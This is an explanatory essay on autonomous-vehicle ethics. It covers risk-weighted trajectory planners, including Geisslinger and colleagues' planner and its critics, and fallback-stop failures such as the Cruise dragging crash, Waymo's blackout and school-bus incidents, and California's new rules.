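Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use one method for both ordinary driving and emergencies. Their planner, which they developed at the Technical University of Munich and published as open-source software, repeats four steps several times during a manoeuvre:

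1. It generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one creates for each road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, depending on whether they meet requirements such as a limit on risk.
3. It calculates a cost for every trajectory in the best level that has any.
4. It drives the cheapest one for a single time step and then starts again.

The risk to a person is the probability that they will be in a collision multiplied by the harm they would suffer. To estimate the probability, the planner uses a neural network that predicts where each road user will be at each moment. Each prediction is a bell-shaped distribution centered on the most likely position. The planner then calculates how much of that distribution overlaps with the space the car will occupy.

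The harm estimate starts from how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed:

change in A's speed = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner then uses an S-shaped curve fitted to US crash records to convert the change in speed into the probability of at least a serious injury on a standard medical scale. The curve also accounts for the part of the vehicle involved. The planner uses one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

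A trajectory lasts several seconds, and its risk changes from moment to moment. The planner uses the highest value instead of adding the values up, because they mostly concern the same possible collision.

Geisslinger and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind her, however much time passing would save. In ordinary driving, the car weighs risk together with comfort and progress towards the destination. When no trajectory is valid, it takes the least bad one available, judged by risk alone.

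### Four principles in one sum

The cost of risk combines four principles, each with a weight w:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount

- Average risk is the sum of everyone's risk divided by the number of people. Minimising it is the utilitarian part, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle.
- Inequality is the average difference in risk between every pair of road users.
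- Greatest harm is the worst injury that any collision on the trajectory could cause, regardless of how unlikely it is. Geisslinger and colleagues take this from the maximin principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. The exponent γ (gamma) is at least 1 and makes the term smaller, because otherwise very unlikely crashes would count too much.
- The responsibility discount reduces how much the planner counts the risk to people who created the danger.

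Someone can be responsible in three ways: by breaking a traffic rule, by driving a heavy vehicle that endangers others, or by having had more options than the other party, like a driver who runs into the back of another car. The planner gives each person a responsibility score of at least 0 and less than 1, so that nobody's safety stops counting entirely. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the scores will discourage people from running in front of cars they know will stop.

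Lawlor's *Freak Wind* case is a problem for this discount, because a car can hardly detect who is to blame. Geisslinger and colleagues concede the same about someone running for her life, and they leave open how large the discount should be for each kind of violation.

The formula as printed in 2022 also has a flaw. It divides total risk by the number of people but does not divide the discounts. With three road users, each person's risk has a weight of one third. If one person's responsibility is 0.5, her discount outweighs this, and these two terms reward the car for putting her in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent that, so they probably meant to average both terms. A wrong sign or a missing division is hard to spot in a cost function, but anyone can check whether a car that is supposed to brake in its lane does so.

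### Two trajectories and three road users

The principles can disagree even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose a cyclist swerves around a pothole into the path of a car with one passenger, while another driver approaches in the opposite lane. To use invented figures, the car can brake in its lane, with a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist, or brake while steering towards the centre line, which certainly misses her but has a 2% chance of clipping the oncoming car.

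| | Brake in lane | Steer towards the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to passenger | 1% × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 2% × 0.2 = 0.0040 |
| Risk to cyclist | 1% × 0.6 = 0.0060 | 0 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 0 | 2% × 0.2 = 0.0040 |
| Total risk | 0.0062 | 0.0080 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.0060 | 0.0040 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average difference between people | 0.0040 | 0.0027 |

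A car that minimises total risk brakes in its lane, but one that protects the worst-off person steers towards the centre line. It steers because braking in its lane would expose the cyclist to a higher risk, and a much worse injury, than anyone faces if the car steers. The inequality term also favours steering.

Equal weights let the greatest-harm principle decide almost alone, so they aren't a neutral way to settle the disagreement here. The two trajectories differ by 0.0006 in average risk and by 0.4 in greatest harm, because the planner never multiplies greatest harm by a probability. Even with an exponent of 10, the greatest-harm term differs by about 0.006, ten times the difference in average risk. If the designers choose an exponent so large that this term almost disappears, the car still steers because of the inequality term. It brakes in its lane only if they also give average risk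 more than about 2.2 times the weight of inequality.

The inequality term can favour a trajectory that is worse for everyone. A trajectory that put all three people at a risk of 0.0061 would be worse for each of them than braking in lane, yet it would score zero for inequality, the best possible score. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The other terms normally keep the car from choosing such a trajectory, but that depends on the weights.

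The planner can also have a maximum acceptable risk, which works like a fixed rule. If the designers set it at 0.005, the risk of braking in lane exceeds it and the risk of steering does not, so the car steers without comparing costs.

### Simulated drives and a published criticism

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations in cities, in the country and on motorways. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimises only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignores risk. They weighted all the principles equally, but the responsibility principle played no part because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

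Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison uses only the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it put other people at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. It shifted some risk from them to the car, reducing their risk by more than it increased the car's.

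These risks are the planner's own estimates. In the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are reasonable, but the simulation still provides little direct evidence that the ethical planner would injure fewer people.

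The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 and drew a critical response, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the response's objections that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

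Maximin is an example of a principle taken out of context. Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, not for deciding who bears a one-in-a-hundred risk for two seconds. Someone who is worst off in one traffic situation may be the safest in the next.

The cyclist example supports the point about opposing principles, but conflict between them is not in itself a defect. Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because they think none is sufficient alone, and ranked rules conflict too. With a strict ranking, however, people know in advance which rule takes precedence, whereas in a weighted sum this can change from one situation to the next, and the designers may not know where it changes.

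### Whose view of the risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that planners, including the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, estimate risk using only the car's own information and so ignore how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. For example, a self-driving car may overtake through another driver's blind spot and then cut in ahead. The car has measured the gap and determined that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver has no warning and could be alarmed or swerve.

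Their point about uncertainty is valid, but they also say that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party. That seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values for the same collision.

Their own planner estimates each risk twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. It then minimises one of three costs. The egoistic cost counts only the car's perspective, the altruistic cost counts only the other road user's, and the collective cost is the average of the two. In every case, the planner balances risk against following its route at the intended speed.

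Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 hand-made T-junctions, 71 hand-made merges, and 65 from recorded traffic on US Highway 101. They set the other drivers' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high. Each scenario needed seven runs in total, with only one for the egoistic planner, because this setting doesn't affect its driving.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The collective planner hardly slowed the car at the T-junctions, where the car covered about 52 metres on average with either planner. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result. It put the car at considerable risk without making others consistently much safer than the collective planner did.

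In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well. When they were less certain, it slowed down and joined behind the next vehicle. This sensible behavior answers part of the complaint that risk-calculating cars are unpredictable, because the planner counts its own unpredictability as a risk to others.

The evidence has clear limits. A planner designed to minimise the collective cost should score well on it, so the informative result is how little the car gives up. About 80% of the scenarios were T-junctions, and none of the three groups centred on a pedestrian stepping out. The other vehicles did not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty levels by hand, because models of what other drivers expect a car to do are still at an early stage.

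### Predicting injuries before a crash

Davnall objects that a car seldom has enough information to justify a swerve. The objection is stronger against a planner that needs a probability and an injury estimate for everybody, because an error of half a percentage point can reverse its decision. In the cyclist example, if the true chance of clipping the oncoming car is 1.5% and not 2%, the total risk of steering falls from 0.0080 to 0.0060. This is lower than the total risk of braking, so a car that minimises total risk should steer.

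Current prediction software makes larger errors than that. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that WaleNet, apparently the same network that Geisslinger and colleagues use, often gave physically impossible predictions. It was overconfident, especially in the first moments of a prediction, which matter most in an emergency. Whenever a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration, Tolksdorf's team replaced it with a simpler one that assumed a constant speed and rate of turning.

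In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use the risk measure of Geisslinger and colleagues to train a driving system by trial and error. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, the system practises on them more often. It learns to drive efficiently while keeping its accumulated risk to others below a limit. For pedestrians and cyclists, though, Li and Okhrin use the paths people followed in the recordings, with random noise added. This largely removes a difficulty that a real car would face, such as predicting whether a child will run or stop.

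The physics calculations can also be wrong. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) describes a system that always steers to minimise the severity of injuries. In its scenario, a car with two people inside can either hit a rigid barrier or steer into two pedestrians. The system estimates the pedestrians' injuries from the impact speed and the occupants' injuries from how far the front of the car would crumple. It then puts both estimates on a common scale and chooses the option with the lower score.

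In Pickering and Burnham's worked example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with both targets about 10 metres away, and brakes at 5 m/s². The system predicts an impact at 17.3 m/s. To reach the pedestrians, the car turns its front wheels by 8.6 degrees, which at 20 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of nearly 24 m/s², about three times what the grip of a dry road allows. The model leaves out detailed friction forces, so it predicts injuries for a swerve that the tyres could not perform. The real car would slide, and nobody could be sure what it would hit.

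Another problem is that Geisslinger and colleagues add up the risks only for road users the car has detected. In Santa Monica, the nine-year-old girl was behind a queue of vehicles, so the planner would have left her out of the sum until she emerged and would have had no reason to slow down for her. Designers could add a probability that somebody is hidden there, but they would have to choose its value, as they do with the RSS limit for hidden pedestrians.

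Estimates can be useful even when they are inaccurate. In Lawlor's truck case, the probabilities could be off by a factor of ten and swerving would still lead to far fewer expected deaths. A designer worried about errors could let the car leave its lane only if the calculation favours doing so by a wide margin, and have it brake otherwise. Lawlor would still object to endangering the person on the pavement, even if the numbers were right.

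### Who chooses the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend any particular weights or maximum acceptable risk. They want society to agree on them, starting with studies of what road users prefer, and suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently. Li and Okhrin observe that such planners often need careful tuning. An engineer who raises one weight because the car hesitates at junctions may also change whom it endangers in an emergency, without anyone having discussed that effect.

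Letting each owner choose the weights seems a poor solution, because a cyclist beside the car would bear some of the consequences of a choice she didn't make. She also couldn't know which setting an approaching car was using. A single public setting would avoid this, but few people could work out from a list of weights and an exponent what a car would do on their street.

Published weights have an advantage over learned or secret preferences because outsiders can run the planner on the cyclist example and see who bears the risk. This check only works if the manufacturer also publishes the harm model and the predictions, since changing either can have the same effect as changing a weight.

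### The rider with the helmet

The philosopher Patrick Lin is known for another objection to minimising injury, which Goodall also raises. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. If the helmet reduces the expected harm from 0.5 to 0.3, a car that minimises injury will aim for the rider who spent money to protect himself. If cars behaved like this, riders would have a reason to stop wearing helmets, and over time more of them might die.

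Personal characteristics lead to the same problem. Goodall cites the safety researcher Leonard Evans, whose figures show that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same crash. A car that could estimate age from a camera image and was programmed to minimise deaths would hit the younger driver.

Geisslinger and colleagues avoid both cases by leaving personal characteristics out of their harm model, which uses mass, speed, angle and point of impact. This is in line with what ethics committees and the law in many countries require. As a result, the planner minimises expected injury less accurately than it could. They decided in advance that fairness matters more than accuracy here, much as Lawlor decides in advance that people in safe spaces must be protected.

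Mass raises a similar question. Suppose an empty 1,500 kg robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h must hit one of two stationary cars, which weigh 1,000 kg and 2,500 kg. The crash would change the lighter car's speed by 30 km/h or the heavier car's by about 19 km/h, so a planner that minimises harm would hit the heavier one. Goodall considers it morally unacceptable to target vehicles because they are safer. But a heavy car, unlike a helmet, also puts other people in more danger, which is a reason to treat the two differently. Geisslinger and colleagues give heavier vehicles more responsibility for this reason.

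### Fixed rules also distribute risk

In the cyclist example, all three versions of the braking rule keep the car in its lane, because steering out would endanger the oncoming driver. The cyclist then bears 0.0060 of the total risk of 0.0062, or about 97%. Nobody who wrote the rule chose that share, but it follows from the rule. A designer who calls the calculating planner unfair to someone should be prepared to defend this result too.

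The designer also cannot say that the car simply did nothing. Geisslinger and four co-authors pointed out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021) that a planner computes every trajectory it follows and has no default, unlike a trolley, which runs along its track unless somebody intervenes.

Traffic authorities already distribute risk without saying so. Geisslinger and colleagues give speed limits and minimum distances as examples, since both trade some safety for faster traffic. The RSS parameters make the same trade-off.

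Supporters of fixed rules can accept all this and still prefer them. Under Lawlor's rule, a person's risk depends mainly on where she is, which she can usually see and often control. Under a weighted sum, it also depends on how many people are in other vehicles, how heavy those vehicles are and what exponent the designers chose. Fixed rules need a justification because they distribute risk, but that doesn't mean a calculation would distribute it better.

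Designers could use the risk calculation to choose a simple rule for the car to follow, which would avoid some of the calculation's weaknesses. They could run Héder's rule and Lawlor's through thousands of simulated emergencies, estimate how much risk cyclists, pedestrians and passengers would face under each, and publish the results before choosing. They would not need to finish within a tenth of a second, and they could repeat the comparison with different harm estimates to see whether the result changes.

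## Stopping as the fallback, and when stopping does harm

Fixed rules and risk calculations both need working sensors and a roughly accurate picture of the road. Designers need another rule for a car that has lost a sensor, hit something or reached a junction its software can't interpret. According to Fortune (2025), engineers generally program driverless cars to stop when the software is uncertain.

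The goal of the fallback is a minimal risk condition, which usually means a standstill. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk does not have to be minimal. For example, a car stopped across the exit of a fire station could meet the definition.

### From trigger to restart

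The fallback has five steps:

1. The software detects a fault, a collision or a situation outside its operational design domain.
2. It chooses between stopping in the lane and pulling over.
3. The car comes to a standstill, usually with its hazard lights on.
4. It contacts remote assistance, where a person can look at its camera images and give it information or advice.
5. It starts again once the problem is settled, or staff come out to recover it.

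In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the software still steers and brakes while a person in an office answers a question or suggests a route.

A rule to stop when in doubt works only if the software detects that something is wrong. It doesn't help if the software treats a flooded road as an ordinary one. In May 2026, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

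The choice in the second step depends on the traffic behind. Stopping in the lane is quick and needs no space at the side, but other drivers have to avoid the car. Suppose one of them is driving at 65 mph (105 km/h) on a freeway, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s². She needs about 96 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until she is 60 metres away and she can't change lanes, she hits it at about 87 km/h.

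Pulling over removes that danger, but the car has to keep moving or start moving again, and it needs reliable information about what is beside and under it to do so. A car that is damaged or can't correctly interpret its surroundings may not have that information.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Koopman reconstructs the crash from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis. Cruise commissioned both, and Koopman recommends assuming that they present the company as favourably as possible.

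The woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She had passed in front of the Cruise car and reached the next lane when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph, and its driver fled. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph (30 km/h).

According to the technical report, the car would have missed her if it had started braking at that moment. The stopping formula gives the same result only if the car responds very quickly. At 8 m/s² the car needs 4.2 metres to brake, which leaves less than 0.3 seconds to detect her and build up brake pressure. The software sent the braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

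| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car reaches a standstill |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a fault mode, and the car slows down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with her largely under its rear |

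The car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. If it had stayed still, she would still have been badly hurt, but it would not have dragged her.

The car moved because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and pulling over makes sense after a side impact. The laser scanners could not detect her properly so close to the car's body, and the software had lost track of her. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying what they were. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) if the spinning wheel had not caused it to stop sooner.

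Even the technical report states that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. It identifies no hardware or software fault. Koopman concludes that engineers must also look for functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but its design can't cope with the situation.

Koopman suspects that Cruise chose such a quick pull-over because its designers were under pressure to keep cars from blocking the road. Stalled Cruise robotaxis had held up traffic in San Francisco that summer and drawn heavy criticism. Neither report examines why the company made that choice.

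He proposes that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. In this crash the wait would have been short, because the staff connected within five seconds. They said they saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. Checking under the car seems well worth blocking the lane for a few more seconds.

Staying put would be more dangerous on a freeway, where a car that waits in a fast lane exposes its own passengers to a crash from behind. Designers could handle this with a ranking like those used to choose trajectories. After contact with an object that might be a person, staying still would take priority over clearing the lane. The ranking would still have failed in this case if it had applied only to front impacts, because the software misclassified the collision, so applying it after every collision is safer.

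Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. Koopman finds no sign that its staff called the emergency services, and a bystander did so two minutes after the crash. The emergency crew had to use the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, according to Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025).

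The Waymo car in Santa Monica followed a better sequence. According to the NTSB, the car stopped, and a remote agent in Michigan called 911 before directing it to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. That crash was also much easier to interpret, because the girl had walked away.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars caused trouble because so many of them stopped at once. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and quotes a local newspaper's observation that they were blocking intersections.

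Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns crossing, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes also sent a request for a person to confirm before they crossed, a precaution Waymo had introduced when it had few cars on the road. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

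Such a system fails abruptly once requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars normally send 5, so no car waits long. If a blackout raises this to 12, the queue grows by 2 every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will be stopped at its junction for 12 minutes. These figures are invented, because Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how long the cars waited.

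A human driver who hesitates at a dark traffic signal delays a few people. One unusual event can make many cars in a fleet hesitate at once, and the cars that stop add to the congestion that is confusing the others. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

Waymo then changed the software so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and can cross dark junctions "more decisively", in the company's words. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and extend its training for police and fire crews. The update should reduce the number of questions cars send to staff during the next blackout, but it relies more on the software's decisions at busy junctions without lights, where pedestrians and impatient drivers are also improvising. More staff on call would have let people keep checking those decisions,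 although the company would have to pay for staff it seldom needs.

Outsiders can't yet judge whether Waymo struck the right balance. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society argues that the company should be much more forthcoming about such incidents. CBS News reports that Waymo cars disrupted traffic again during the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, but doesn't explain why.

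### The school bus in Austin

Remote staff can also give a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms, so drivers in both directions had to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

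Three human drivers then passed the bus from behind. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth driver went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave the wrong answer.

The car had correctly chosen to stop, and the failure came at the restart. The software let one reply outweigh whatever had made it stop, which is risky even if the staff are usually right. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that children are boarding is still

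(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

The car should therefore stay where it is. If the software had started with an estimate of 50%, the same answer would have lowered it to 5%. The NTSB has not published the software's actual estimate, so outsiders can't tell which case this one resembles.

Designers could let an agent's answer always keep the car stationary, but release it only if the sensors no longer detected flashing lights or a stop arm. Designers could also require a second agent to agree, which helps if the two make separate mistakes, but less if both are looking at the same unclear picture. Either change would keep some cars waiting longer, and a second agent would double the work for those questions. After the blackout, Waymo was instead trying to cut the number of checks.

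### A rule against getting in the way

An earlier Waymo recall over cars passing school buses had a different cause. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a software feature meant to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could detect that it was in the bus's way and drive past to clear its path.

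In rulebook terms, the software ranked not obstructing a priority vehicle above staying stopped for a school bus. This ranking had caused no known trouble until August 2025, when Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Using the new predictions, the cars' software calculated that they were obstructing the bus. The engineers had changed only the predictions, but the change exposed a bad ranking that they had probably never tested in this situation.

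Cruise's pull-over was also meant to get a stationary car out of other people's way. In both cases the designers were responding to a real complaint about robotaxis, but the car then moved when it should have stayed still.

Waymo reversed the ranking in an update that reached every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025. The January incident in Austin came after the update, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents came after it. Waymo told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation, and one of the main sources of evidence in Austin was the cameras on the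 buses.

The incidents have also drawn attention to the remote workers who answer the questions. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance in a letter of 31 March 2026, which says that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers vary widely.

A third kind of restart failure involved no remote worker. On 8 May 2026 a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of him. According to the summary of the company's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would assume the officer was still there and his order still applied. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.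 A stopped car needs to keep its reason for stopping in memory until something shows that the reason no longer holds.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

By the summer of 2026, the clearest complaint about stationary robotaxis came from emergency crews. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with the crews' work. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, the same term Koopman had used for Cruise, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

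The letter names no companies and describes no specific incidents (Carrier Management, 2026). According to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the details point towards Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. Officials in Austin reported that a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, according to Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

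The letter combines two problems that need opposite fixes. A car that drives into a fire scene should have stopped sooner, while a car stopped in front of an ambulance should move. If engineers tune the software to stop at the first sign of flashing lights, fewer cars will probably drive into fire scenes, but more will block ambulances.

The better response depends on what the emergency vehicle is doing. If it is behind the car and wants to pass, the car should pull aside or drive on to the next gap. If it is parked across the road ahead, the car should stop well short and turn round. If an ambulance crew is treating someone beside the car, the car should not move at all. A human driver usually works this out from a glance and a hand signal. Software has to recognise the vehicle, predict its path and interpret gestures, which is difficult to require of a fallback meant for situations the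 car can't interpret.

NHTSA told companies to concentrate resources on the problem but gave no technical requirements. It said it would arrange meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions, and threatened enforcement against companies that fail to address serious safety concerns.

### California's 30 seconds and two minutes

California chose deadlines instead. The state's DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, and the provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July, as Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* records. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main duties:

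- Companies must answer calls from police, fire and ambulance crews within 30 seconds over a two-way link.
- Local emergency officials can send companies a message that closes an area to driverless cars. Within two minutes, the companies must direct their cars to leave it and must keep others out.
- Emergency crews must have access to a system for overriding the car manually.
- Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for qualifications and training.
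- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised.

These rules are easy to check by timing the company's answer. They also remove the need for software to make some of the hardest judgements. For example, if the fire department has already closed a block to the car, the car doesn't have to recognise a burning building there from smoke and flares.

The 30-second deadline is only for answering, though, and the car may still be standing there when somebody does. A paramedic whose way is blocked has to stop, reach the car's voice link, wait for an answer and explain the problem. An ambulance travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. The rule would have helped the crew at the Cruise crash, who needed a car to stay still, more than it helps an ambulance trying to get past.

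Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) likewise describes the two-minute deadline as applying to the company's instruction to its fleet. Cars in heavy traffic may take much longer to get out. The measure suits a fire that lasts for hours, or a blackout like the one in San Francisco, where officials could have cleared a district before the junctions jammed. An order to leave would be disastrous for a car with a person underneath, so the company still has to check each stationary car before letting it move.

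Neither deadline covers the questions the cars send to remote staff. A company could answer every fire crew in 10 seconds while its cars waited 12 minutes for permission to cross a junction. Companies must report immobilised cars, which should at least let the DMV see such delays.

The rules may also face a legal challenge. The law firm Covington points out that the required voice link is vehicle equipment, which NHTSA regulates, and that federal law might override the state's requirement.

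### Closed lanes on the freeway

The new rules let the DMV restrict where a company's cars may drive, and it soon used similar powers against Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, which police call a traffic break. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 11 November the DMV barred the company from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard".

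The DMV gave particular weight to Waymo's earlier, similar incidents. According to CBS News, Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after those incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The November incidents came after both corrections. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that the car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

Once a car on a freeway has failed to recognise a closure in time, stopping and pulling over are both risky. If it stops in a live lane, a driver behind may hit it at high speed. If it pulls over into the closed lane or onto the shoulder, it may reach the place where people are working. In the incident on Interstate 280, the car briefly used the shoulder to get round the police. A self-driving car therefore has to recognise the closure early enough to change lanes or take an exit while it is still driving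 normally.

Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company also suspended freeway service in other states. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars over closed lanes. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* counts eight incidents in Waymo's filing between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of them led to a collision or an injury.

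Removing freeways from the operational design domain is a fallback for the whole fleet, and it is much easier to verify than a rule for what each car should do when it reaches a row of cones. It doesn't remove the risk, because passengers who would have taken the freeway travel through city streets instead. Speeds there are lower and stopping is safer, but the cars meet more pedestrians, school buses and ambulances.

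## How ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists turn a principle into a requirement

California's deadlines are easy to turn into requirements, because anyone can time whether a company answered a fire crew within 30 seconds. Ethical principles are harder. Many people accept that a car should put human life before property and should not weigh people by their personal characteristics. A German expert report, a German statute and an EU regulation all contain versions of this principle, but a programmer could not write code from any of them.

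### One principle in three texts

Germany set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, and it reported in June 2017. The legal scholar Kirchmair writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that this report was the basis for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, the first attempt anywhere to comprehensively regulate self-driving cars on public roads.

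Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act now requires every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system. In TU Braunschweig's English wording (2023), the protection of human life has "the highest priority", and the system may not provide for "any further weighting based on personal characteristics" when a risk to one person or another is unavoidable. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, also gives human life the highest priority and bars "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".

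| | German ethics commission (2017) | Section 1e, Road Traffic Act | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and property | Life comes before animals and property | Life has the highest priority among the interests the law protects | Life has the highest priority; no mention of property |
| Personal features | No distinctions, for example by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution | No "further weighting"; no examples | No "weighting"; no examples |
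| Passengers and others | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people | No rule | Lives outside the car must not rank below lives inside it |
| Numbers of people | No offsetting of victims, but a general aim of fewer injuries may be justifiable | No rule | No rule |

The EU clause on passengers stops a manufacturer from selling a car that protects its buyers at the expense of pedestrians. It still allows a car to give its passengers lower priority than the people outside, so it would not protect the passenger in Lawlor's example, where a car on a mountain road could drive off a cliff to spare five pedestrians.

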